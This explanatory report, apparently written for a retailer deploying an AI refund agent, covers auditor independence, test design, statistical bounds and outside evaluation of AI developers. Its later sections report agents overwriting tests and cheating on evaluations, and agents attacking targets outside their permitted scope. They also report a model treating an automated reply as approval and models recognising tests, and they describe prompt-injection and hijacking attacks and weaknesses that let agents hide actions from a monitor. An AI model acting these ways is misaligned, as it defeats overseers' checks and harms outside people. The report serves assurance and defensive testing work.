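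The lowest of the three grades is useful as a warning but is a poor basis for ranking. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared all 64 possible combinations of grades in a mathematical model. Averaging the three grades overstated the protection against the worst kind of fault in 92.2% of combinations, while taking the lowest overstated it in 26.6%. But among combinations whose lowest grade was 1, the share of those faults detected ranged from 0% to 51.6%. They therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

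The evidence scale also works poorly for some ordinary records. A payment ledger that the auditor obtains directly from the processor may have no digital signature or outside witness, so it would get a low grade on the checklist even though neither the vendor nor the retailer can alter it.

### Why a second reviewer may miss the same fault

The grade for shared components matters because two reviewers with the same weakness provide less protection than their number suggests. Let *a* be the chance that the agent misses a fault, *b* the chance that the auditor misses it, and *r* the correlation between their misses. Then:

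P(both miss) = *ab* + *r* × √[*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)]

Suppose the agent and the auditor each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the correlation is zero and both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8 percentage points, so both miss 12%. Of 1,000 improper refund requests, the agent would let 200 through. An independent auditor would catch 160 of those, but an auditor with a correlation of 0.5 would catch only 80. At a correlation of 1, the auditor would catch none.

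Adding more auditors of the same kind helps less than a buyer might expect. If *n* auditors all have the same pairwise correlation *r*, they are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

At a correlation of 0.5, two auditors are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, nine to 1.8 and 100 to 1.98, and adding more never raises the total above two. A vendor that advertises ten AI reviewers therefore tells the buyer little unless it also explains how they differ.

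Using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges scored text rather than auditing agents, so the figure may not apply to audits. Knight and Leveson found a similar problem in conventional software in 1986. They tested 27 programs written separately to one specification, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because some inputs are hard for everyone to handle.

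The limit of two describes how much a buyer can learn from an average of the auditors' verdicts. It doesn't determine how often the whole panel would miss a fault. Taiko Toeda, who replicated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, showed that this rate depends on why the auditors' misses coincide. If each auditor misses 10% of faults and the correlation is about 0.44, then in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model all nine miss the same fault 4.64% of the time. Toeda fitted another model to the same miss rate and correlation and got 0.94%.

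### The 5.9% detection figure

Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate how well an ordinary internal audit would work. In their example, an internal team has a second agent from the same model family re-check a purchasing agent's work from ordinary logs. They calculate that this audit would find and report only 5.9% of the faults the purchasing agent had missed, such as a duplicate invoice with altered payment details.

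This figure is calculated from assumed parameters. The authors assumed that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first, so the second agent catches 9.9% of what the first missed. They also assumed that the internal team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, which gives 5.9% (0.6 × 9.9%). When they varied these two assumptions, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out anything the human auditors would find themselves, so the figure shouldn't be quoted as the detection rate of real internal audits.

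The same model gives a worst-case detection rate of 8.9% for an outside firm that uses the agent's model family, and 51.6% for an internal team with different technology and well-protected records. If a retailer decides from this to spend on better tools before worrying about who hires the auditor, it is relying heavily on another assumption, that a firm paid by the company it audits reports 90% of what it catches.

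The Gujarat results suggest that 90% may be too high. Auditors there falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits, and because some plants really did comply, the share of violations that went unreported must have been higher. Pollution audits in one Indian state are an imperfect guide to software audits elsewhere, but the researchers measured what the auditors concealed. A retailer should not treat different technology as a substitute for an auditor that is free to report bad news.

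### AI systems as auditors

An AI auditor's main advantage is coverage. It could read every conversation in which the refund agent refused a refund and look for valid requests, work that a person would quickly find tedious. Its most obvious weakness is prompt injection. If hidden text in a customer's email causes the agent to pay, the auditor will read the same text, and a model from the same family may well be manipulated too. Models also tend to favor their own writing, so an auditor could be too lenient when judging explanations from an agent built on the same model.

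A short conventional program can do some checks without AI, such as adding up the refunds on each order and listing any total above $200. It has no language model to deceive, and anyone can run it again and get the same answer. It can still fail if it reads incomplete data through the same connection as the agent, or if its programmer misunderstood the policy and applied the limit to each refund instead of each order. Even so, the retailer should use such a program for the refund limit and keep the AI auditor for questions that require reading, such as whether a reply revealed another customer's address.

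False alarms could quickly use up the time saved. If an AI auditor wrongly flagged 1% of the 200,000 conversations, somebody would have to review 2,000 a month, which would take about 67 hours at two minutes each. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model doesn't penalise false alarms, so it will always favour more auditing. But they recommend that auditors report their false-alarm rate alongside their detection rate wherever they have measured both, because an auditor that flagged everything would never miss a fault.

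The AI auditor also needs to be checked, and rechecked after adoption, because its model provider, like the agent's, can change the model without notice. In *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a system that links each piece of evidence about an AI auditor to the configuration that produced that evidence. When they switched RepoAudit, a tool that looks for bugs in code, from one OpenAI model to another, the system stopped accepting the old model's results as evidence about the new one.

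The system updated its verdicts for 1,000 separate settings in 1.62 seconds. But Lupo and colleagues measured only the speed of those updates, not how well RepoAudit finds bugs or how their approach compares with others. The retailer's simplest precaution is to keep a set of conversations with known faults and run the AI auditor on them regularly, especially after any model change.

Human auditors may not be supervising their tools very closely. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 2025 review by the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, which found that none of the six largest audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's rules, an AI system may gather evidence and suggest explanations, but a named person must sign the opinion and have the authority to withhold it. That gives the buyer someone to hold responsible, although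 automation bias could affect that person too.

### Overseeing the auditors

Buyers have few ways to tell a careful auditor from a careless one, so several proposals would give that job to another body. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" for companies that develop the most capable models, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US non-profit body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final approval from the government.

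They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and would impose waiting periods on people moving between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. The authors also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Two of them work for AIUC, which gives readers another interest to bear in mind, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

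Oversight would help, but Gujarat already had certified auditors and penalties for false reports when 29% of audits contained false passes. An oversight body that only checked qualifications and read paperwork could easily produce the same result. To be useful, it would have to repeat some of the work, such as rechecking 20% of an auditor's refund samples against the ledger. It would also need to publish how often its results differed from the auditor's, so that buyers could see which firms to avoid.

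Another limitation of the US accounting model is that listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, even though the board Congress created in 2002 can investigate and fine auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but lawmakers did not adopt the idea. AI developers would probably resist random assignment just as firmly.

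### An auditor for the refund agent

Without waiting for any of these bodies, the retailer can ask its insurer to choose the audit firm, agree a fixed fee before work starts and pay it through the premium, so that the firm answers to the insurer. The insurer could then have a second firm re-check one in five of the sampled orders without warning. The insurer has its own bias, since a harsh report might justify a higher premium or help it reject a claim, so the retailer should have the right to see the evidence and correct factual errors before the report becomes final.

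If the auditor uses an AI system to read conversations, that system's model should come from a different family than the agent's, and the audit report should name both models. The retailer will need the vendor's permission for some of this work, which is much easier to get before signing the contract than after a dispute.

If a small retailer's insurer doesn't want to hire the audit firm, the retailer can hire it instead, as long as the contract requires the firm to send its full report directly to the insurer, whatever the result.

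## Testing how the agent behaves

The refund agent's records cover only requests that customers have already made. To learn how it would handle a new one, the auditor or the retailer has to run the agent and observe what it does. Much of the work happens before the first test, when they decide which outcomes would be harmful and build a safe environment where they can try to cause them.

### From harmful outcomes to test cases

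The retailer should start from the outcomes it wants to prevent and write ordinary and adversarial test cases for each. A tester who works from the product's feature list instead will mostly confirm that the features work.

| Harmful outcome | Ordinary case | Adversarial case | What the scorer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds on one order exceed $200 | A customer returns two items from a $340 order | A customer splits one claim into several small ones | The payment ledger's total for that order |
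| The wrong person gets the money | Someone asks about a gift that a relative bought | Someone supplies another customer's order number | The card that received the payment |
| The agent reveals another customer's order | Two customers share a surname | An email contains hidden instructions to forward order details | The orders it opened and every message it sent |
| The agent refuses a valid refund | A customer gives the right order number but the wrong date | A valid claim quotes a suspicious-looking email | Whether the ledger shows the refund that was due |

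Without the last row, an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score. The row is easy to forget because a wrongly refused refund saves the retailer money, at least until the customer complains.

Ordinary cases deserve as much testing as attacks. Customers mistype order numbers, ask about two parcels at once and change their minds halfway through, and the systems behind the agent sometimes fail. Researchers at Princeton recommend repeating identical tasks, varying what the user writes and injecting faults. For example, if the refund service pays a customer $80 but times out before confirming, an agent that tries again may pay the customer twice.

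### A sealed copy of the shop

The test copy should use the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as the live agent. It should have invented customers, a dummy payment processor and a mailbox that delivers nothing outside the test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned the importance of that last precaution in July 2026. In its cybersecurity exercise, agents attacked a simulated network but also had live internet access. AISI found 19 cases, across 10 of 122 runs, in which agents acted outside the limits of the test, and some of those actions targeted real people and organisations. OpenAI, whose model was involved in two of the cases, reports that the instructions named the permitted networks but didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.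 The retailer should therefore state the limits of a test in the instructions and make sure the agent cannot exceed them.

Mistakes in the simulated environment can also distort the result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later exercise in which two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run. A faulty router setting had let a model reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which made the task easier than AISI intended. The network also had no human defenders. The result was still considerable, but it doesn't show how often the same models would succeed against a company with people defending its network.

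The refund agent's test copy could easily go wrong in a similar way. If somebody forgot to switch on the $200 limit in the dummy refund service, the agent would look more dangerous than it is. If every invented customer had only one order, the agent would look safer, because nobody could test whether it mixes up a customer's orders.

The tester also has to reset the copy after each case. If one test refunds order 5512 and the next asks for the same refund, the agent will correctly refuse, and the scorer may record that it wrongly rejected a valid claim. Before testing the agent, somebody should complete every task by hand or with a simple script to prove that each one is possible.

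### Scoring the result, not the agent's account of it

To check a refund, the scorer should compare the ledger, the order database and the mailbox before and after the test, and ignore any closing message from the agent such as "I've refunded $80 to your card." The scorer should also look for changes that nobody requested, and fail an agent that refunds the right $80 but then emails the customer's order history to a stranger.

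Even specialists make mistakes in designing and scoring tests. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Seven had faults in how they scored results, and a partly different set of seven had faults in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts that let an agent pass without the skill being tested.

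One of the ten benchmarks, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wanted something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an unchanged database as success. An agent that returned only empty replies therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%.

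In 3.6% of the benchmark's retail tasks, the scorer only checked whether the reply contained certain text from the database. An agent that printed the whole database would have passed, even though that would be one of the worst things it could do at a real retailer. The benchmark's maintainers may have fixed these faults since 2025, but a retailer writing its own tests could easily repeat them.

Scoring can also be too harsh. In the browser section of another benchmark, OSWorld, changes to real websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points.

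An easy way to find such faults is to run two dummy agents through the tests, one that does nothing and one that grants every request. If either scores well on the whole set, the tests need fixing before anyone uses them on the real agent.

The agent must also have no access to the scorer. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of models' cyber skills. A support agent with three tools has fewer opportunities to cheat, but it can look up the expected refund if the tester stores it in the order database that the agent reads. *Automating ML for Science*, a 2026 study of research agents, uses a better setup, which keeps the agent away from the held-back test data and has a separate evaluator calculate every score.

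Some outcomes can be judged only by reading the conversation, such as whether a reply identified another customer. Reading 30,000 test conversations at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, so testers often use a second language model as a judge. After a joint testing exercise with other countries, AISI advised testers to define categories that don't overlap, give guidance on ambiguous cases and stress-test the judge's instructions. It also wanted human reviewers to record more than pass or fail, for example whether the agent's reasoning was consistent, because an agent can reach a harmless result by luck.

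People should read every reply the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes. They should score that sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, because a reviewer who knows the judge passed a reply will be inclined to agree.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the agent makes a wrong refund with probability *p* in each test, independently of the others. The chance of *n* tests in a row without a wrong refund is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, a tester sets that chance at 5% and solves for *p*:

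(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 3,000 tests produce no wrong refunds, the 95% upper bound on the wrong-refund rate is about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. The true rate may well be lower, and could be zero, but the tests haven't ruled out 200 wrong refunds, which could cost the retailer up to $40,000 a month.

| Tests with no wrong refund | 95% upper bound | Wrong refunds a month at that rate | Cost at $200 each |
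|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 | $400,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 | $40,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 | $4,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2 | $400 |

The same formula gives the number of tests needed to find a rare fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations, a tester needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999), or about 30,000 tests.

One wrong refund in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.16%, or 316 wrong refunds a month. If a vendor corrects the agent's instructions, reruns only the failed case and then reports 3,000 clean tests, it has combined results from two different agents.

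The calculation also assumes 3,000 independent tests, but testers often reach a large total by repeating a smaller number of cases. They need to repeat cases because the agent's behaviour varies, but ten runs of one case are much more alike than runs of ten different cases. The earlier formula for auditors who share weaknesses gives a rough correction. If testers run 300 cases ten times each and the results within a case have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs count as about 545 independent tests. The upper bound is then about 0.55%, or 1,100 wrong refunds a month. If the agent always did the same thing in a given case, the 3,000 runs would count as only 300 independent tests.

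The bound also applies to human checks on the scoring. Suppose an AI judge flags 60 of 3,000 replies for revealing personal data, and people read 300 of the other 2,940 and find no breaches. Up to 1% of the unflagged replies, or about 29, could still contain one.

Testing everything 30,000 times would be wasteful. If the refund service enforces the $200 limit, its code will handle the same request the same way each time. A tester can read that code and try a few amounts around the limit, including two refunds of $150 on one order. The large samples should go to decisions that only the model makes, such as whether a complaint qualifies for a refund. Moving a decision from the model into ordinary code can therefore reduce testing more than any statistical refinement.

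For the remaining tests, the retailer should decide in advance how many to run, or at least what rule to use for stopping. Otherwise a tester under pressure can stop after a lucky run. AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues testing where the results are still uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This is a sensible way to save money because the rule depends on precision, not on whether the results are favorable.

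### Test cases that don't resemble real use

The bound applies only to conversations like those in the test. Suppose 1% of the retailer's conversations concern a partly refunded order, and the agent gets 5% of those wrong, which makes 100 wrong refunds a month. If the test set contains no such orders, the agent could pass 3,000 tests, or 3 million, without revealing the fault.

Drawing the test cases at random from real conversations would help, but a sample of 3,000 would still miss this fault about 22% of the time. A tester who suspected a problem with partial refunds would have a 95% chance of finding it with 59 partial-refund tests. Random sampling is good for estimating the agent's overall failure rate, but targeted tests are much better for finding particular faults. The retailer needs both and should report the results separately, because a combined failure rate would not be accurate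 for either real customers or the hardest cases.

A retailer that hasn't launched its agent has no conversations with it to sample. It can use old chats between customers and human staff, with the personal details replaced, although people may write differently to software. Chats about returns in June will also differ from those after Christmas.

In September 2026, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its most capable released model at the time, to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

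### Attackers who adapt

An agent's failure rate can rise suddenly without any change to the agent. An attacker who finds wording that makes the agent fail will use it repeatedly and perhaps sell it, whereas a customer who makes an unusual request by chance may never make it again.

A January 2025 US government study shows how much a fixed set of attacks can miss. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested agents in simulated offices, banks and travel services. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to prompt injection. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for this model, using one set of office tasks to design them and another to measure them. The best succeeded 81% of the time. The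 new attacks also worked in the other simulated settings, which the testers had not designed them for.

A buyer could have concluded from the 11% result that the model was fairly safe, but the result for the same model was 81% when only the attackers' effort changed.

CAISI also measured how repeating an attack affects its success rate. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always be enough. Repeated attacks must therefore have worked far less often on some tasks than on others, which is one reason to report each harmful outcome separately. The tasks also ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and an average gives these equal weight.

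The number of attempts matters for the refund agent because trying again takes little effort or expense. Someone who automates 1,000 conversations has a 63% chance of at least one success with an attack that works once in 1,000 tries, a rate that looks negligible in a test report. The retailer should limit how often one account can ask for refunds, and the testers should make as many attempts as that limit allows a customer.

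Those 2025 tests used a model that is now two years old. Newer models resist known attacks better, but people still find attacks that work. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model.

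CAISI found sharp differences between models in how many attacks succeeded, and more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, while the reverse was less common. A tester with a small budget could therefore start by trying attacks that have worked on resistant models against the vendor's agent. A buyer comparing two vendors should also ask for the results of the same attacks on both agents, since a newer model isn't necessarily safer.

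Finished products have weaknesses that tests of the model alone won't find. In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two conventional security flaws and at first thought neither was exploitable. They later combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which worked about half the time. A network specialist and a prompt injection specialist working separately might each have concluded that their part was safe.

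No one can calculate an upper bound on the success of attacks that have not yet been invented. A report on adversarial testing should therefore state how many people attacked the agent, how long they spent, how many attempts they made and whether they could adjust their methods after each failure. "Three specialists spent ten days and obtained no refund above the limit" is a modest claim, but a buyer can judge how much assurance it provides.

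### Agents that recognise a test

Everything so far depends on the agent behaving in a test as it would with real customers. That assumption has become less safe as models get better at noticing their surroundings. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent in a sealed environment and took steps to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research.

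A model that identifies its situation as a possible test might behave better than usual. It might also behave worse, because it treats its actions as having no real consequences. The second possibility complicated AISI's most striking result of 2026, which Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*.

In one study, researchers gave three OpenAI models difficult security exercises with a named target and what looked like accidental internet access. In most scenarios, the model began with notes saying every earlier attempt had failed. Other AI models simulated the responses of all the computers and people involved, so the tested models could not affect real ones. The researchers wanted to see whether a model would attack outsiders to reach its target, for instance by slipping harmful code into software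 the target uses (a supply-chain attack).

GPT-6 Astra reached the final stage of such an attack in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did, though it was tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended only because the model used up its budget, so longer tests might have produced higher rates.

Astra's reasoning often discussed whether its surroundings were real, and it sometimes gave the simulation as a reason to go ahead. Souly and colleagues accept that this may have contributed to the result, but they don't think it explains the behaviour away. Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. It also reported errors in the simulation that weren't there, once stating that a 64-character code had 63 characters and so must be fake. Whether or not the surroundings were real, Astra attacked something that wasn't among the targets its instructions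 allowed.

The result is a poor estimate of how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote scenarios to provoke this behaviour and switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block it. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding notes that OpenAI's own comparison rated Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, the opposite of AISI's ranking. Both results could be accurate, since the two organisations used different scenarios. A buyer should be wary of any claim that one model is "safer" unless the test resembles the buyer's own use.

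Some of the details are useful even to a retailer whose agent will never attack anyone. In the ten scenarios that had triggered this behavior most in early trials, Astra reached the final stage in 26 of 50 runs. The researchers then added one sentence to the instructions stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the count fell to 4 of 49. Clear instructions evidently help, but an 8% failure rate is far too high for a control that protects money.

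In those ten scenarios, Astra also asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as approval. A retailer's chat system might send a similar message when a supervisor is away. The testers should test that situation and confirm that the refund service still refuses a payment that needs a supervisor's approval.

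The retailer can make its test copy harder to recognise. Customers with names like "Test User 1" who all bought a $100 item on the same day are an obvious sign of a test. Invented orders should have the same spread of prices, dates and mistakes as real ones, and the dummy services should respond at normal speed. The retailer can then compare the test with live conversations. If the agent refunds 12% of damaged-item claims in the test and 19% of similar claims from real customers, the test copy differs from the shop in some way that affects the agent's behaviour, even if the model's output never mentions a difference.

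Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) quotes AISI's conclusion that a full assessment also requires spotting failures that no earlier model has shown, which AISI calls an urgent and unsolved problem. AISI designed this test after its own incident in July.

### Reading a vendor's test results

Suppose a vendor announces that its agent went through 3,000 evaluations "with no critical findings". The announcement doesn't give a reader enough information to apply the 0.1% bound. The 3,000 evaluations might be 300 cases run ten times. Most might concern offensive language and only 50 involve a refund, in which case the upper bound for wrong refunds is about 6%. The result also depends on how findings are graded. A tester could easily class a wrong refund of $150 as moderate, and an agent that made dozens of them would still have no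 critical findings.

A high failure rate can also be hard to interpret. If 8% of tool calls in a set of adversarial tests were wrong, the share of customers who get a wrong refund may be lower than 8%, because the testers were trying to cause errors. It may also be higher, because the testers may have overlooked the cases this agent handles worst.

Lupo and colleagues want each test result tied to the configuration, a specific claim, a period and the decision it is meant to support. Their system treats missing evidence as inconclusive. If a vendor's report omits how many tests involved refunds, the buyer should likewise treat refund handling as untested.

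A more useful report would give separate counts for each harmful outcome. For example, version 4.1 might have made no wrong refunds in 3,000 different ordinary conversations, while attackers obtained an improper refund in 2 of 40 scenarios when allowed 25 attempts at each. The report would also describe both successful attacks in enough detail for the retailer to check whether its own refund service would have stopped the payments. The second result would be less flattering than "no critical findings", but the retailer could act on it before launch.

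## Relying on assurance from the company that built the model

The retailer's testers can attack the refund agent for weeks without learning how the developer trained the model, who can change it or how it misbehaved before release. The vendor's auditor usually can't find out either. Both depend on the documents the developer chooses to publish and the outside reviewers it chooses to give access to. Outside reviewers gained much better access during 2026, but a buyer still needs to know how much of each review the developer controlled.

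### How a SOC 2 report treats the model developer

A vendor can treat a supplier in its SOC 2 report in one of two ways. Under the inclusive method, the vendor's system description covers the supplier's controls, the supplier's management signs its own statement about them, and the auditor tests them along with the vendor's. Under the carve-out method, the vendor describes the service it buys and lists the controls it assumes the supplier operates. The auditor doesn't test those controls but does examine how the vendor monitors the supplier, for instance whether somebody reads the supplier's own audit report each year.

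The inclusive method requires the supplier's cooperation, and a model developer with thousands of business customers has little reason to admit an auditor for each one. The retailer should therefore expect a carve-out, which would leave these matters unexamined:

- whether the developer can change the model without changing its version name, and who approves such changes;
- who at the developer can read customers' conversations, and how long the developer keeps them;
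- how the developer protects the model and its customers' data from theft;
- whether the developer warns vendors when it finds that the model obeys hidden instructions.

Suppose the vendor's report covers January to June, and in April the developer released an update that made the model easier to manipulate. The auditor could test every control at the vendor and correctly issue a clean opinion, because the update happened outside the boundary.

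The usual remedy is to ask for the developer's own SOC 2 report and compare the dates. If that report ends in March, no auditor has examined the developer's controls from April to June. Companies often cover such a gap with a bridge letter, in which management states that nothing important has changed, but auditors don't verify the letter. A vendor that buys the model through a cloud company may name only the cloud company as its supplier, so the retailer should ask who trained the model.

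Even an inclusive report would cover only the developer's controls and say little about how the model behaves.

### System cards as evidence

Developers publish a system card with most major models, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the cards for its GPT-6.2 models cover whether agents get round explicit refusals, mislead users about obstacles, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Some of this is relevant to the retailer, because a model that often exceeds its permissions in simulated office work is a poor choice for an agent with refund credentials.

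OpenAI calls these tests proxies, because nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter. The company is still working to extend the tests to more of the software that surrounds a model, more realistic workloads and longer interactions. It almost certainly hasn't tested the vendor's product with the retailer's refund policy.

OpenAI also compared test results with behaviour in production. Models that often reasoned about what an evaluator wanted heeded warnings more often in production than in similar tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production. If that finding holds up, a system card is more useful for choosing between two models than for predicting how often either will misbehave.

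New models can also make old tests less informative. METR's *Notes* describes work by Girit, Hariharan and Shor at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. They had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait.

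A buyer should treat a system card as a statement by the responsible party, since no independent practitioner has given an opinion on it. The developer chooses the tests and the wording. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports and has resigned, says AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", as quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson mainly criticises the companies' culture, which doesn't prove that the cards contain errors, but few people outside OpenAI's management know more about how it prepares its cards.

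The failures a developer admits are the most credible part of a card, because the developer had a reason to leave them out. If a developer reports in the card that its model sometimes obeys other agents that lack authority, the retailer's tester can add that case to the test set.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of developers. The levels differ in scope and in how much the auditor takes on trust. At the higher levels, auditors examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

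| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company supplies | Much of what the company says | Mainly a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information | Less of what the company says | More of the company's risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
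| AAL-3 | Deeper than AAL-2 | Fewer assumptions still | All relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Deep enough to expose deception | The auditor can rule out deception that would materially affect the result | All relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |

An auditor's access can extend to a model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. It should increase with the scope of the audit and the level of assurance.

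Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels out of reach technically and organisationally, and want developers, governments and philanthropists to pay for research and early trials. AAL-4 is difficult because an auditor would have to rule out deception by establishing that the developer had not withheld a training record, altered a log or presented a different model from the one in use. Each check needs evidence the developer could not have edited, but the developer normally runs the computers that hold it.

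The retailer's auditor could still cite an AAL-2 audit of the developer for risks such as theft of user data, but not for the vendor's own refund controls.

### Outside evaluators at the developers

Companies use the phrase "independent evaluation" for very different arrangements. METR's review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was one of the more limited ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only a company's report can spot weak reasoning, but they can't check whether the facts are right.

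Evaluators with access to a developer's systems can find problems that the developer's own report would omit. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, tried to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes, so a buyer has only OpenAI's word for them.

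Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised outside evaluators access like that of employees a month earlier. The six can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees. Other evaluators have narrower access, and some need Anthropic's permission to publish.

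Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the developer. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR still isn't independent. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic compares the arrangement with the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, but banks can't remove those inspectors.

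By policy, METR takes no payment for its assessments, and METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A developer therefore can't pressure METR by threatening to withhold next year's fee, as Gujarat's factories could with their auditors, but it can still end the access METR needs to do its work.

The team is also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a company of this kind. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. METR's reports should therefore state which parts of the company its staff did not reach.

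OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall well short of Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic. The engagements are short, the evaluators can speak only to certain staff, and none will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That check was one of the main reasons Amodei proposed embedding evaluators.

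Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has the most clearly defined task of the four. Its team of six will assess whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether any model attempted it during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt. To support a claim that no model ever attempted subversion, OpenAI would need records complete enough to show every attempt, which few companies could produce.

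Under the other agreements, Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which sounds more like consultancy than audit. METR's part is described below.

| Engagement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic's internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review; it did neither |
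| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring | Internal code, documents and some technical staff for three weeks | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No approval needed; METR may describe redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff for four months | OpenAI may request removal of confidential details, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
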